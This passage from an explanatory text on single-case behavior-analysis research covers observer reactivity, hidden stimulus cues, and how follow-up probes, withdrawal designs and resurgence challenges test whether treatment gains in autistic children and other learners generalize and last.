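| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

Open observation raised the scores and changed the ranking. Nurses scored well above physicians when observed openly, but slightly below them when observed covertly. A hospital that used the open scores to decide who needed more training would have chosen the wrong group, or at least had no good reason for its choice. The gap between open and covert scores also varied too much for a simple correction. Subtracting 25 points from every open score would be roughly right for the wards but badly wrong for intensive care.

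Some groups react much less. *Video Surveillance Captures Student Hand Hygiene Behavior, Reactivity to Observation*, a 2014 study in Kenyan primary schools, used cameras to record whether pupils cleaned their hands after using the toilet, with and without an observer present. Overall, the rate was 1.08 times as high with an observer, but the 95% confidence interval (0.98 to 1.19) included 1, which would mean no difference. The ratio was 1.22 (1.02 to 1.46) in schools that had received soap and 1.02 in schools with hand sanitizer, where the interval also included 1.

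On days when an observer came, pupils cleaned their hands after 55% of toilet visits made before the observer arrived and 66% of those made afterward. The increase may reflect reactivity, but it may also reflect the time of day, since the visits before the observer arrived were earlier. If pupils knew about the cameras, "video alone" was also a milder form of observation, and the comparison would understate the effect of being watched.

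An observer can also make a behavior less frequent. *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations*, 2025 guidance for behavior analysts, describes a study by Simmons and colleagues in which food stealing was quicker and more frequent when the participant was alone than when someone was present but paying no attention. If a researcher had treated such stealing and then tested for it with an adult in the room, the adult's presence alone might have produced a score of zero. The guidance suggests using one-way mirrors or video recording to observe behavior that people hide.

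Most of this evidence comes from people doing their jobs or pupils washing their hands, and none of it measures how much experimenters inflated the scores in the articles that Arredulfo and colleagues reviewed. A nurse may clean her hands because she expects a bad report if she doesn't, and a four-year-old may share because this adult usually has stickers. But in both cases, observers who score the behavior only while in plain view cannot tell how much of it depends on their presence.

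For some skills, the absence of adults is the whole point of the test. In *An evaluation of two procedures for training skills to prevent gun play* (2004), researchers randomly assigned 31 four- and five-year-olds to the National Rifle Association's Eddie Eagle program, to behavioral skills training (instruction, demonstration, practice and feedback), or to no training. They then tested the children in three ways:

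| | Says the safety message | Does it in a supervised role play | Does it in a realistic test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eddie Eagle program | yes | no | no |
| Behavioral skills training | yes | yes | no |

A researcher who stopped at the first test would have judged both programs effective. After the second, they would have recommended behavioral skills training. That was the better program, but its pupils did not use the skills in the realistic test either. The study does not establish that the supervisor's absence was the reason, because the place and the task also changed. A researcher could check by repeating the realistic test with the trainer present. If the children then used the skills, the trainer's presence would be the missing cue.

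### Using errors to find the wrong cue

Rincover and Koegel found the hidden cues by testing features of the treatment room. Horner and colleagues proposed narrowing the search by looking at the kinds of mistakes a person makes after training, and they describe four patterns.

When the wrong cue controls the right behavior, the person responds wherever that cue is present, even where responding is a mistake, and fails to respond where it is absent. For example, a student who has learned to cross the street when somebody else starts to cross will do well at a busy crossing full of careful people, but will wait indefinitely at an empty one and follow a reckless pedestrian into traffic. Counting safe crossings at the busy corner would not reveal either problem.

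An old habit can also be stronger than a new skill. An 11-year-old boy who did not speak grabbed things and yelled to get what he wanted. His teachers taught him to ask with hand signs, but he kept grabbing and yelling until the training took place in the settings and at the times of day when he usually grabbed. An earlier probe in one of those settings would have given a low score for signing, and a researcher might have concluded that he had not learned the signs well enough. Horner and colleagues suggest instead that the settings still controlled grabbing more strongly than signing. More practice in the training room would help only if the problem were that he had not learned the signs well enough.

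Restricted control means that a person attends to only part of the right cue. Horner and colleagues saw this in a man learning to fit resistors, small electronic parts with colored stripes, into a circuit board. He learned to put a resistor with red, blue and brown stripes into a certain set of holes, but then put a red, green and orange one and a red, brown and black one into the same holes. Both wrong resistors had a red stripe, so he was evidently going by that stripe. If the testers had given him only red, blue and brown resistors, he would have scored 100%.

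In the remaining pattern, students respond to the right cue with the wrong movement. Students who had learned to push the buttons on vending machines kept pushing when a machine had a lever to pull. They recognized the new machine as a vending machine, but their training had included only one way of operating one.

A tester can detect the crossing and resistor errors only by including some situations in which the person should *not* respond. Horner and colleagues call these negative examples and recommend making them as similar as possible to the situations in which the person should respond. They also argue that improved performance in a single new setting cannot rule out control by an irrelevant cue.

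The greeting shows how this works. Suppose the therapist and the nurses all wear the same uniform. The child should wave when a person walks up, and need not wave at somebody passing at the far end of the hall. A researcher tries each combination ten times and gets these invented results:

| Waves in ten tries | Person in uniform | Person in ordinary clothes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks up to the child | 9 | 1 |
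| Passes at the far end of the hall | 8 | 0 |

If the researcher had tested only nurses who walked up to the child, the child would have scored 90%, an excellent result with new people. The complete table shows that the child is responding to the uniform, whether or not the person walks up. If the number in the lower left had been 0 instead of 8, the child would be waving only when a person both wore a uniform and walked up. A child with that result has learned that the approach matters and now needs practice with people in ordinary clothes. The child in the table needs that practice too, but also has to learn not to wave when nobody has walked up.

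Horner and colleagues therefore disagreed with the usual definition of generalization. Stokes and Baer had defined it by where the behavior occurs, but Horner and colleagues define it as the spread of stimulus control, which requires a new stimulus to control the behavior. If a child learns to answer a printed card in one room and then answers the same card unaided in another, Stokes and Baer would count this as generalization. Horner and colleagues argue that the same card may still control the answer, in which case nothing has generalized. Their definition makes it harder to mistake a portable cue for a general skill. It is also harder to apply, as they admit, because in everyday settings it is often impossible to say which stimulus a person is responding to. Parents who want to know whether their child can answer the card at school may not care which definition is correct, but they would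 want to know if the child can answer only that card.

A learner's errors can suggest which cue the learner is using, but the same errors can have more than one explanation. Horner and colleagues describe preschoolers learning to count musical notes who gave every note a count of one. They suggest the children may have noticed only some of the features that distinguish the notes, such as the stem or the dot. But a child who didn't understand the task, or was tired of it, might also say "one" every time. To check, a tester could show pairs of notes that differ only in the dot and see whether the child's answer ever changes.

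## How do follow-up assessments measure maintenance?

The probes described so far vary where a researcher tests a behavior or with whom, while a follow-up assessment tests it at a later time. Suppose a therapist finishes teaching a child to wave in March, and in June an observer approaches the child ten times and counts eight waves. That score alone can't show that the effect of the training has lasted three months. If the therapist still visits on Fridays and rewards waving with sweets, the training hasn't stopped. If an observer has tested the child every week since March, those tests have given the child about a dozen practice sessions. And if the child waved ten times out of ten in March, the drop to eight could be the start of a decline or normal day-to-day variation.

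### What has stopped by the time of the test?

The usual definition of maintenance allows for the removal of "some or all" of the training, and those two words cover very different tests.

*The Effect of Bug-in-Ear eCoaching on Pre-Service Teachers' Implementation*, in which a coach taught trainee teachers to work with autistic children, is near the "all" end. It followed up with the first trainee 1, 3, 5 and 7 weeks after the last coaching session, and with the other two after 1, 3 and 5 weeks. The coach ran the follow-up sessions the same way as the baseline sessions, so if a trainee still did better than at baseline, help from the coach during the session could not be the reason.

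*Interactive social pragmatic intervention and responsive engagement (INSPIRE)*, a study of a program for autistic toddlers, describes a maintenance phase in which some support continued. The weekly sessions ended and the researchers taught nothing new, but parents kept using the program's strategies, such as prompting eye contact at meals or waiting for a gesture or word before giving the child what he or she wanted. The team gave parents a calendar of monthly tips, and a researcher phoned every week for 10 to 15 minutes to encourage them. If a toddler does well under these conditions, the family learns that a much cheaper version of the program is enough, but not what would happen if the parents stopped prompting.

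A single follow-up session can measure maintenance for one person and the effect of continued treatment for another. By the fifth week of the eCoaching follow-up, the coach had stopped coaching, but a trainee who had learned the procedure well would still be using it with the child. The trainee's use of the procedure would be evidence that the effects of coaching lasted, and the child's good behavior would be evidence that the treatment works.

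*Increasing Face Mask Wearing in Autistic Individuals Using Behavior Analytic Interventions*, a systematic review, found four studies that assessed maintenance, using largely different methods. Ertel and colleagues tested each participant a month after treatment. Frank-Crawford and colleagues removed components of the treatment for half of their participants, who kept their masks on for as long as before. (The next section covers this method.) Hough tested twice a week for two weeks, with inconsistent results. Lillie and colleagues tested two participants after four and eight weeks and found them still at mastery. Because both had already reached mastery during baseline, their scores show that mask tolerance can last two months but give almost no evidence about whether treatment effects last.

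### How long after training, and how many times?

The gap before a maintenance test can be very short. In *An analysis of the generalization of pretend play from real objects*, researchers let children learn actions and words with real household objects and then tested them with toys. The maintenance probe came one day later. The researchers wanted to know whether the children would still show what they had learned after a longer gap between using the objects and the toys. A day was long enough to answer that question, but it does not show whether the learning would last a month.

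That probe also included a prompt that the baseline sessions did not. If a child did not produce the learned play, the tester asked what else the child could do with the toys. Some children may have been able to produce the play at baseline if asked the same question. Asking it in the baseline sessions too would show whether they could.

*Teaching comprehension of double‐meaning jokes to young children* used a more typical gap of two weeks and tested the children on both jokes they had met before and new ones. A child who does badly on such a test may have forgotten how double meanings work, or may understand them but find the new jokes harder. Scoring the old and new jokes separately would help to distinguish these two explanations.

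The number of follow-ups matters as much as the gap. According to *Parent-Implemented Telepractice Autism Intervention*, many studies of treatments that parents deliver collect only two or three maintenance probes, all within six months. Here are two invented children who learned to wave, with the number of waves in ten approaches at four follow-ups:

| | 1 week | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
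| First child | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second child | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Two children can have the same score at 12 weeks even if the first lost some of the skill early and kept the rest, while the second is steadily losing it and will soon be back at baseline. A researcher who tested only at 12 weeks could not distinguish these patterns. A single test at one week would make it look as if both children had kept the whole skill.

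Skills can also last a long time before they decline. A review of skill retention by MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organization, includes a study that tested people after 1, 5, 9, 14 and 24 months. Retention was excellent, and performance fell only after the fourteenth month. If the researchers had stopped at nine months, they would have had three good results and no sign of the later decline. This was not single-case research, and its results are little guide to how long a child will retain a skill such as waving, but any study that ends while performance is still high could miss a later decline in the same way.

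The study also concluded that retention depended on how proficient people were at the start of the interval, not on the type of training they had received. This affects comparisons of teaching methods based on follow-up scores. If one method brings a child to ten waves out of ten and another brings a child to only seven, the first will probably look better three months later, whether or not the method itself improves retention. Training both children to the same criterion makes the comparison fairer.

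### Children who generalized and then stopped

In their study of hidden cues, Rincover and Koegel tested each child outdoors with ten unrewarded requests. Two years later, in *Research on the Difference Between Generalization and Maintenance in Extra-Therapy Responding* (Koegel & Rincover, 1977), they examined what happens when such testing continues for longer. They taught autistic children in a therapy setting and kept recording the children's responses both there and in another setting, where correct responses were not rewarded.

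One child learned in therapy and never responded correctly in the other setting. The others did respond there at first, but then they stopped, although they continued to respond in therapy. The following figures are invented, but they have the same pattern:

| Correct responses in ten | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both children, in therapy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
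| Child who never generalized, outside therapy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Child who generalized and stopped, outside therapy | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

If a researcher ran only the first block outside therapy, the second child would score 90% and be counted as a success. With only a single probe in the fourth block, both children would score zero and the researcher would conclude that neither had generalized. Either result would mislead the therapist. The child who never responded outside therapy may be following a hidden cue from the therapy room, so the therapist should look for it. The other child has already shown that he can respond without such a cue. Teaching him the skill again would waste time, because he stopped responding when he learned that responses outside therapy go unrewarded.

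Koegel and Rincover called this second problem a failure of maintenance, which stretches the term a little because therapy had not ended and nobody had trained the children in the other setting. But their distinction is useful, and it casts some doubt on one-off probes in general. Some of the six children who passed the outdoor test in 1975 might have stopped responding if the stranger had kept asking.

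In a second experiment, Koegel and Rincover tried to make the responding last longer. They varied how often the therapist rewarded correct responses during therapy, and they gave some rewards in the other setting regardless of what the child did. Behavior analysts call these free rewards noncontingent reinforcement, which Payne describes in *An Evaluation of the Effects of Fixed-Time Schedules on Response Maintenance* as rewards that depend only on the passage of time. Children kept responding outside therapy for longer if the therapist had rewarded only some of their correct responses, and also if they occasionally received free rewards in the other setting.

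This is probably because both changes made the two settings harder to tell apart. A child who is used to going without a sweet on most trials takes longer to discover that the sweets have stopped for good. Free sweets outside remove another difference, because the child then gets sweets in both settings.

The result for free rewards has another possible explanation. A sweet given on a timer will sometimes arrive just after a correct response and could strengthen that response by accident. A researcher could check this by holding back any sweet that fell due within a few seconds of a correct response. The result for rewards during therapy does not have this problem, because the change was made in one setting and its effect appeared in another.

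The difficulty of a follow-up test depends partly on how training ended. Ten unrewarded approaches in June are a harder test for a child who got a sweet for every wave in March than for one who got a sweet only occasionally. For this reason alone, two studies could get different results from the same follow-up at the same interval.

### Where the children went next

Lovaas, Koegel and colleagues (1973) had already found how much follow-up results can depend on life after treatment. Their *Some Generalization and Follow-Up Measures on Autistic Children in Behavior Therapy* reports on 20 children. The researchers measured two behaviors they wanted to reduce, self-stimulation and echolalia (repeating other people's words), and three they wanted to increase: appropriate speech, appropriate play and nonverbal social behavior. All the children improved during treatment, some much more than others.

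One to four years later, the children whose parents had learned to carry out the therapy had continued to improve, while those who had gone to institutions had lost ground. Averaging the lasting effects of treatment across all the children, without considering where they had been living, would not have described either group accurately.

Lovaas and colleagues did not assign children to homes and institutions at random, so the environment may not account for the whole difference. Families might have been more likely to keep a child at home if the child was already doing well or was easier to live with. When the researchers briefly resumed therapy with the institutionalized children, some of the lost gains returned, but only temporarily. This is roughly the pattern that would indicate a treatment effect in a reversal design, and it supports the view that these children lost ground at least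 partly because therapy had ended.

The recovery also shows why a low follow-up score doesn't necessarily mean that a skill is lost. A child may still be able to answer a question but no longer do so because nobody on the ward reacts to the answer. One way to check is to retrain the child and count the sessions. If the skill took thirty sessions to teach and only two to reteach, the child had probably retained most of it.

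The children who stayed at home were still receiving therapy from their parents, so their progress is evidence that parents can continue the treatment, but not that a change persists without it. That may be the more useful finding for a family deciding what to do after a program ends, but it cannot support a claim that a year of therapy has a permanent effect.

Results can also differ from one skill to another. In *A follow-up study of early intensive behavioral intervention program for children*, Mounzer, Stenhoff and colleagues (2023) assessed 66 autistic children in Syria three years after they had left a treatment center. This was a group study that used rating scales, not repeated observation of each child. The children were still doing well in several areas, including autism symptoms and adaptive behavior (everyday skills such as dressing), but their social skills might have declined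 since the service ended. Had the researchers assessed only one area, they could have reported lasting benefit or decline, depending on which they chose. Because they did only one follow-up assessment, after three years, they also couldn't tell whether any decline happened in the first months or gradually.

### Following people for years

In *The maintenance of behavioral change*, Foxx (2013) drew on his own programs to argue for long follow-ups. These programs treated addictive behaviors in typical adults, taught language and social skills to people with intellectual disabilities and autism, and reduced severe problem behavior. *Long term maintenance of language and social skills* (Foxx, 1999) reported follow-ups of speech at up to 57 months and of social skills at eight years.

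In *Long-Term Follow-Up of Echolalia and Question Answering*, Foxx and Faw (1990) reassessed six people from three earlier studies, 26 to 57 months after training. Before training, they tended to repeat questions instead of answering them. They learned in training to stay quiet while the trainer asked a question and then to use a cue, such as a picture, to find the answer.

At follow-up, the original trainer or a new person asked participants both practised and unpractised questions. This design is good because it separates outcomes that a single score would combine. If someone answers the trainer but not the new person, the skill has lasted but still depends on the trainer. If someone answers only the practised questions, they may have remembered particular answers without keeping the general habit of listening first.

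Four of the six participants echoed less than at baseline, and a fifth echoed less in some of the tests. Five gave more correct answers than at baseline. These results are encouraging given that nobody had checked on the participants for two to five years. A two-week follow-up could not have shown whether the improvements lasted that long.

A follow-up report needs the score at the end of training as well as the baseline, because a person can lose most of the gain and still do better than at baseline. Suppose a man echoes 90% of questions before training, 5% at the end of training and 60% four years later. He is still 30 points better than at baseline, but he has kept only about a third of his 85-point improvement.

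Long intervals are especially important for behavior that is rare and dangerous. If a man seriously injures himself once every four weeks on average, at unpredictable times, and treatment has no effect, there is still a 61% chance that he will have no injuries in the next two weeks. (For events that occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is *e*⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the number expected, here 0.5.) Over 24 weeks the expected number is 6, and the chance of seeing none falls to about 0.25%. Going 24 weeks without an injury is therefore strong evidence that his behavior has changed, whereas going two weeks is very little evidence. Foxx's *Harry* (1990) reported on a man ten years after treatment for self-injury.

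The longer the interval before follow-up, the harder it is to attribute a good result to the training. A three-year-old who learns to share and still shares at eleven has also had eight years of school, siblings and growing up. Most eleven-year-olds share much better than most three-year-olds without any treatment. Such explanations are weaker for an adult who had echoed questions for decades before training and has not done so since. In either case, measuring a similar, untrained behavior would help, because growing up should improve both behaviors. But if both improve, the training may have generalized to the untrained one.

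People's everyday responses can maintain answering, just as they can keep a child waving once others wave back. The effects of the same training might therefore not last in a place where nobody talks to the residents, which may have been true of the institutions in the Lovaas study.

### When testing keeps a skill alive

Every follow-up session is also a chance to practise. Mutchler and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution of follow‐up sessions influences determinations of skill maintenance*, measured the effect of this practice. They taught nine college-aged students a labeling task with arbitrary names, which the students could not have known beforehand and were unlikely to practise in daily life. The students then had online follow-up sessions over at least 30 days.

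The experiment used an adapted alternating-treatments design, in which each person learns several comparable sets of material and the researcher treats each set differently. It compared two ways of spacing follow-up sessions with a control condition. An equal distribution spaces sessions at constant intervals, while a progressively increasing distribution puts more of the practice soon after mastery (Society for the Advancement of Behavior Analysis, 2023, describing a student's research project). With five sessions in 30 days, an equal schedule might use days 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, and an increasing one days 2, 5, 10, 18 and 30.

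The spacing of practice made no difference for six of the nine students. Two retained more with the increasing schedule and one with the equal schedule. But all nine retained more with some schedule of practice than in the control condition. The study compared each student's own retention across conditions, so this difference could not come from assigning a student with an unusually good memory to one group.

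Spacing also affects when a researcher detects a loss. If a student forgets the labels on day 20, the researcher would detect it on day 24 with the equal schedule above, but not until day 30 with the increasing schedule. If the student forgets them on day 3, the researcher would detect it on day 5 with the increasing schedule, one day before the equal schedule begins. So two students who forget at the same time but are assessed on different schedules can appear to have retained the labels for different lengths of time.

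*Retention During Task Interspersal Versus Varied Instruction* (2023) similarly found that frequent rehearsal of a skill without any consequences worked as well as continued teaching with consequences. The paper recommends that instructors run follow-up probes of mastered material during or between sessions. This is good advice for teachers, but in research the probes can themselves help maintain the skill. If a child passes a weekly probe for three months, the results show that the skill lasts that long with training and about a dozen rehearsals, but not whether it would last with training alone.

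This seems to conflict with Koegel and Rincover's study, in which children stopped responding when they got nothing for it. The first result is probably about forgetting and the second about giving up. A student who rehearses a label is less likely to forget it, and a student who has agreed to take part in a study will usually keep trying to answer. The children in Koegel and Rincover's study still responded in therapy, so they had not forgotten the skill, but they had learned that responding elsewhere earned them nothing. Repeated unrewarded tests can therefore raise or lower a follow-up score, depending on whether the person is more likely to forget the skill or to give up on it.

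Repeated follow-up tests can themselves serve as practice, so researchers can leave some of the material untested until the last follow-up. For example, a child who has learned twenty words could be tested on ten of them every month and on the other ten only after six months. If the child then reads nine of the first ten and five of the second, the second score is the better estimate of retention after six months without practice, and the four-word difference suggests how much the monthly tests contributed. The words must be equally hard for this comparison to work, and assigning them to the two sets at random helps. A single skill such as waving can't be divided this way, so a researcher would need to leave some children untested until the end.

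The effect of testing may also depend on the amount of original training. MITRE describes an experiment by Brown, Briggs and Naylor in which 126 male undergraduates learned tasks requiring quick reactions and target tracking. They concluded that later rehearsal can add little after enough original training. If this holds for the skills that behavior analysts teach, frequent probes would inflate the results most for children who had only just reached the criterion when training stopped.

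Retraining before a follow-up test changes what the test shows. In the study of jokes, children who scored below 15 out of 20 at the two-week check were retrained until they met the criterion again, and were then retested. Retraining was right for the children, but a pass on the later test is evidence about the original training plus a refresher. Only the first check shows whether the original training was enough. New learning might also affect follow-up results. A child who masters ten words in March and ten similar ones in April could mix them up in June. The student project that the Society describes was set up to investigate how learning new material during follow-up affects what was learned earlier.

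## Can removing the training show that a change will last?

A therapist can check whether a child will keep waving by coming back in three months and counting. A quicter way is to stop the training now and see what happens over the next few days. A researcher using a reversal design also stops the training but hopes that the child will wave less, whereas in a test of maintenance the rate of waving should stay the same.

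In *Effectiveness of cognitive analytic therapy for bipolar affective disorder* (2022), a study of a patient's talking therapy, the researchers expected the patient to do better during treatment than during a planned break from it. They also expected the gains to last through follow-up. Both predictions can come true if the patient gets worse in the break, recovers when therapy resumes and then stays well. But if the patient had stayed well during the break, that would have counted against the first prediction, even though it was the kind of lasting improvement the researchers expected at follow-up.

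### What can explain a behavior that persists?

Suppose a child waves on one approach in ten during baseline, nine in ten during training, and still nine in ten in the week after the therapist stops the prompts and sweets. There are at least three explanations:

- The change has lasted, perhaps because other people now wave back.
- The training never caused the change. A friendly roommate arrived in the same week, and the roommate is still there.
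- Some part of the training is still operating. The therapist has stopped giving sweets but still leans forward and smiles in the way that used to come before one.

The count is the same in all three cases, so it can't decide between them. The researcher can, however, make the second explanation much less likely by establishing beforehand that the training works. One way is to run a short reversal early on and a longer removal later, as in this invented record:

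| Phase | Waves in ten approaches |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1 |
| One week of training | 9 |
| First removal | 3 |
| Six more weeks of training, with sweets for only some waves | 9 |
| Second removal | 8 |

The roommate is an unlikely explanation for the drop in the first removal and the recovery after it. The second removal tests whether the change lasts. The two removals had different results, so something must have changed between them, but the record doesn't show what. It may have been the extra weeks of training, the less frequent sweets, or the other residents' habit of waving back. The child has also learned that sweets can stop and come back, and may be waving in the second removal because he expects them to return.

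A multiple baseline design shows that training caused the children's waving without needing the waving to drop early on, so all the children can keep waving after their training ends without weakening the evidence that it worked.

Neither design addresses the third explanation, because both provide evidence about what started the behavior but not about what keeps it going. To address that explanation, the researcher needs to list every part of the training, including the therapist's presence, and check which parts are still in place.

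### Removing the training one piece at a time

Removing all of the training at once is a severe test. If waving drops sharply, the therapist knows that the child still needed some part of the training, but not which part. In *Toward a Methodology of Withdrawal Designs for the Assessment of Response Maintenance*, Frank Rusch and Alan Kazdin (1981) described three ways to remove training more selectively. All three start after the researcher has shown that the full package works.

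| Design | First step | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential withdrawal | Remove one component of the package | Remove the remaining components one after another |
| Partial withdrawal | Remove one component, or the whole package, for only one person, behavior or setting | Use the result as a warning of what removal might do to the others |
| Partial-sequential withdrawal | Remove part or all of the package for one person, behavior or setting | Remove components from the others in turn, in light of the first result |

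Sowers and colleagues (1980) taught adults with intellectual disabilities to leave for work breaks and lunch on time and to return on time. The training combined instruction beforehand, feedback afterward and a card with pictures of clock faces. A package like this suits sequential withdrawal, in which a researcher removes one component at a time. The researcher can first stop the instruction and keep measuring punctuality. If it holds for several days, the researcher stops the feedback too. If punctuality then drops, the worker still depends on the feedback, and the researcher restores it.

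Removing the last component needs the same care as removing the first. If a worker is punctual with only the card in a pocket, this shows that the card is enough. That may be all an employer wants to know, since a card costs almost nothing and needs no trainer, but it doesn't show that the worker would be punctual after losing the card.

Partial withdrawal limits the damage if the behavior stops when training is removed. If three children have learned to wave, the therapist might stop the sweets for only one of them. If that child stops waving, the other two are still being trained, and the therapist can reduce their sweets more slowly. The partial-sequential design extends this precaution to a plan for the whole group.

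Street crossing shows why such precautions matter. In *Training Severely Handicapped Students to Cross Partially Controlled Intersections*, Vogelsberg and Rusch (1979) taught three students to approach the curb and stop, look in all directions, step off when no cars were coming, and walk across. The students received instruction beforehand, feedback as they crossed, and repeated practice on the parts they found especially hard. When the feedback stopped, looking declined. The researchers eventually added rehearsal and modeling to get the students crossing independently.

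An overall score could have hidden this problem. If each of the four groups of skills counts equally, a student who does everything except look scores 75%. That would be a good score for handwashing, but a student who crosses a street without looking could be hit by a car. Vogelsberg and Rusch recorded the skills separately, so they could see that looking was the missing skill.

It makes sense that looking would be the first skill to decline, because a student can cross a quiet street just as well without it. Stepping off the curb, by contrast, gets the student across every time. Once the trainer stops commenting, looking has no obvious benefit until a car comes. This explanation is a guess, but a trainer could test it by comparing quiet streets with busy ones.

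Researchers also remove components one at a time to find out which parts of a treatment produce its effect. Dallery and colleagues call this a dropout analysis and say it is limited because some components produce changes that can't be undone. If a smoker stays off cigarettes after losing access to a counselor, the counselor may have been unnecessary or may have had a lasting effect in the first month. For someone studying maintenance, a lasting effect is a success. To distinguish the two possibilities, a researcher could give other smokers the program without a counselor from the start.

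Rusch and Kazdin cautioned that showing gradual withdrawal was needed requires a comparison with abrupt removal. Without that comparison, a worker who stays punctual while the researcher removes training components over six weeks might have stayed just as punctual if the researcher had removed them all at once.

Later research on a related problem has made that kind of comparison. Children who have learned to ask for what they want instead of hitting or screaming usually get it every time they ask at first. Their therapists then have to reduce how often asking works, because parents can't always say yes. Most do this in small steps. *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning* (2025) compared small steps with much larger drops. The old behavior returned in 15 of 25 cases with large drops (60%) and 9 of 13 with small ones (69%). An earlier study by Strohmeier and colleagues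 had found a wider gap in the same direction, with the behavior returning in 13 of 24 cases with large drops (54%) and 16 of 18 with small ones (89%).

So gradual reduction doesn't seem to be as protective as it sounds, at least by this measure. But the difference in the 2025 paper is small enough to be due to chance, and the paper reports that the behavior came back slightly more strongly on average after the large drops. It also recommends a study planned in advance with more equal groups, because therapists may have chosen small steps for the children they were most worried about.

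The other limit that Rusch and Kazdin gave concerns partial withdrawal, in which researchers remove training from one person first to predict what will happen to the others. The prediction can be wrong because people differ. For example, one child may keep waving because a talkative nurse works on that ward, and the next child doesn't have that nurse. A good result from the first child is therefore a reason to try removing the second child's training while still counting how often that child waves.

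### Challenging the behavior instead of waiting

Removing the training shows how well a behavior lasts when it faces no particular challenge. Some researchers instead introduce a challenge and measure how much the behavior changes. They are testing what they call durability, which *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* (2025) defines as how far desirable behavior persists, and problem behavior stays away, despite challenges. The review regards such challenges as inevitable once a treatment moves from a clinic with highly trained staff to a home or school.

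Much of this work concerns functional communication training. A child who hits people to get out of a task learns to ask for a break instead, perhaps by touching a card. Asking now earns the break, and hitting no longer does. The treatment often works quickly, but it depends on somebody honoring the request. Berg, Ringdahl and colleagues (2015), in *Resurgence of Mands Following Functional Communication Training*, list some ordinary reasons why nobody might: a new caregiver doesn't recognize the request, the wait grows too long too fast, or the thing the child wants isn't available. ("Mand" is the behavior analyst's word for a request.)

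When requests stop working, hitting may return even though it still earns nothing. Behavior analysts call this resurgence. Berg and colleagues describe an experiment by Volkert and colleagues in which problem behavior returned in two of three children within ten minutes after requests stopped being rewarded. In a second experiment, only every twelfth request was rewarded, and problem behavior returned within ten minutes in every child. An observer who had seen only the treatment sessions would have had no warning of this.

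Wacker, Harding and colleagues (2011), in *An evaluation of persistence of treatment effects during long-term treatment*, built such disruptions into the treatment of eight young children. During treatment, the children did part of a task and then touched a card attached to a switch to get a short break. Before treatment and periodically during it, the researchers ran extinction probes, sessions in which the children did not get the usual reward for finishing the task, asking for a break or behaving destructively.

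*An Evaluation of Resurgence During Functional Communication Training* (Wacker, Harding and colleagues, 2013), a sister study, describes the procedure in detail. The mothers of three children ran the probes in their living rooms, with coaching. A mother asked her child to do a small task, such as putting a red block in a bucket, and showed how. If the child hadn't done it within 30 seconds, she asked for something similar. She blocked any hitting or throwing without comment and did not respond to requests for a break. Each session lasted five minutes and included about ten tasks.

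In the 2011 study, destructive behavior often dropped quickly once treatment started, but often recurred in the early probes. Treatment continued until appropriate behavior held up during the probes and destructive behavior no longer returned to its baseline level. The researchers then tried four further challenges:

- They lengthened the unrewarded sessions from 5 to 15 minutes.
- They gave the child an unfamiliar task.
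- They took away the card and switch.
- They let destructive behavior earn a reward again, alongside appropriate behavior.

These extra challenges caused only mild to moderate disruption. That is impressive, especially for the last one, which imitates a tired parent giving in. The challenges also help address a weakness in the stopping rule. If treatment ends as soon as a child passes a probe, some children will pass because they are having an unusually good day. Researchers can check for this by presenting a different challenge soon afterward.

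Wacker and colleagues suggested that persistence under challenge could serve as an alternative definition of maintenance. In *The Long-Term Effects of Functional Communication Training* (2017), a review of several projects in children's homes, Wacker, Schieltz and colleagues go further and call the analysis of persistence an explicit technology of maintenance. Destructive behavior fell by an average of 90% across the projects, and the reductions often lasted after treatment.

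The new definition lets a team measure persistence while it is still treating the child, so it can act on a bad result. A follow-up six months later comes too late for that. But passing a challenge during treatment doesn't guarantee that the child will be doing well six months later. It is evidence about what would happen if somebody ignored the child's requests for a few minutes, and the family might face many other problems in that time.

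Progress can be slow, as it was for the children in the sister study. Observers divided videos of the sessions into six-second intervals and recorded the percentage that contained destructive behavior. For Jasper, who was not yet two, it started at 24% in unrewarded sessions with the switch in view and 41% without it. It was zero by the last three sessions of his first round of treatment. But the behavior returned in probes after about eight weeks, five months and seven months, although the last probes were less bad than the first.

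The results were different for Rose, aged three, who completed every task in the probes after about five months, but whose destructive behavior came back and whose requests nearly vanished. If the researchers had measured only task completion, they would have reported perfect maintenance. Her mother still praised each finished task during the probes, as she had in treatment, so this remaining part of the training may also explain some of Rose's persistence.

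Wacker and colleagues also acknowledged that they didn't know what parents were doing between visits. A parent who sometimes gave in to hitting would have kept the hitting going, and the probes would then have measured the effect of giving in as well as the durability of the treatment.

### Why might longer treatment help?

The Iowa researchers explained their results with behavioral momentum theory, which treats a behavior a little like a moving object. Past rewards give the behavior mass, and a disruption such as extinction is a force that slows it down. In this theory, rewards for asking disrupt hitting while they last, but they also add mass to hitting because the child is earning more rewards in the same place and with the same people.

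Shahan and Sweeney (2011) turned this into a model of resurgence. A simplified version gives the level of the old behavior, as a share of its original level, as

10^(−*t* × (*a* + *c*) / *m*)

where *t* is the time since hitting stopped earning rewards, *a* is the disruption from rewarding the new behavior, *c* is the disruption from no longer rewarding the old one, and *m* is the mass. When requests stop working, *a* drops to zero but *m* stays as it was.

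With the made-up values *a* = 4, *c* = 1 and *m* = 10, four weeks of treatment reduce hitting to 10^(−4 × 5 / 10), or 1% of its original level. If requests then stop working, hitting rises to 10^(−4 × 1 / 10), or about 40%. After 20 weeks of treatment, the same disruption gives 10^(−20 × 1 / 10), or 1%. This fits the children in the 2011 study quite well. They looked much better in treatment than in the early probes, and the difference shrank over many months.

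However, children who stayed in treatment longer had also been through more probes. They had repeatedly found that hitting got them nothing even when asking failed, and this might have helped them as much as the extra months of treatment. A researcher could separate the two effects by treating some children for just as long but saving their first probe until the end. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that longer treatment helps, since it did not reduce later resurgence in the data the paper analyzed. The theory explains why a child can do well in treatment and badly in a probe, but its prediction about long treatment has weaker support.

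### Teaching children to cope with "no"

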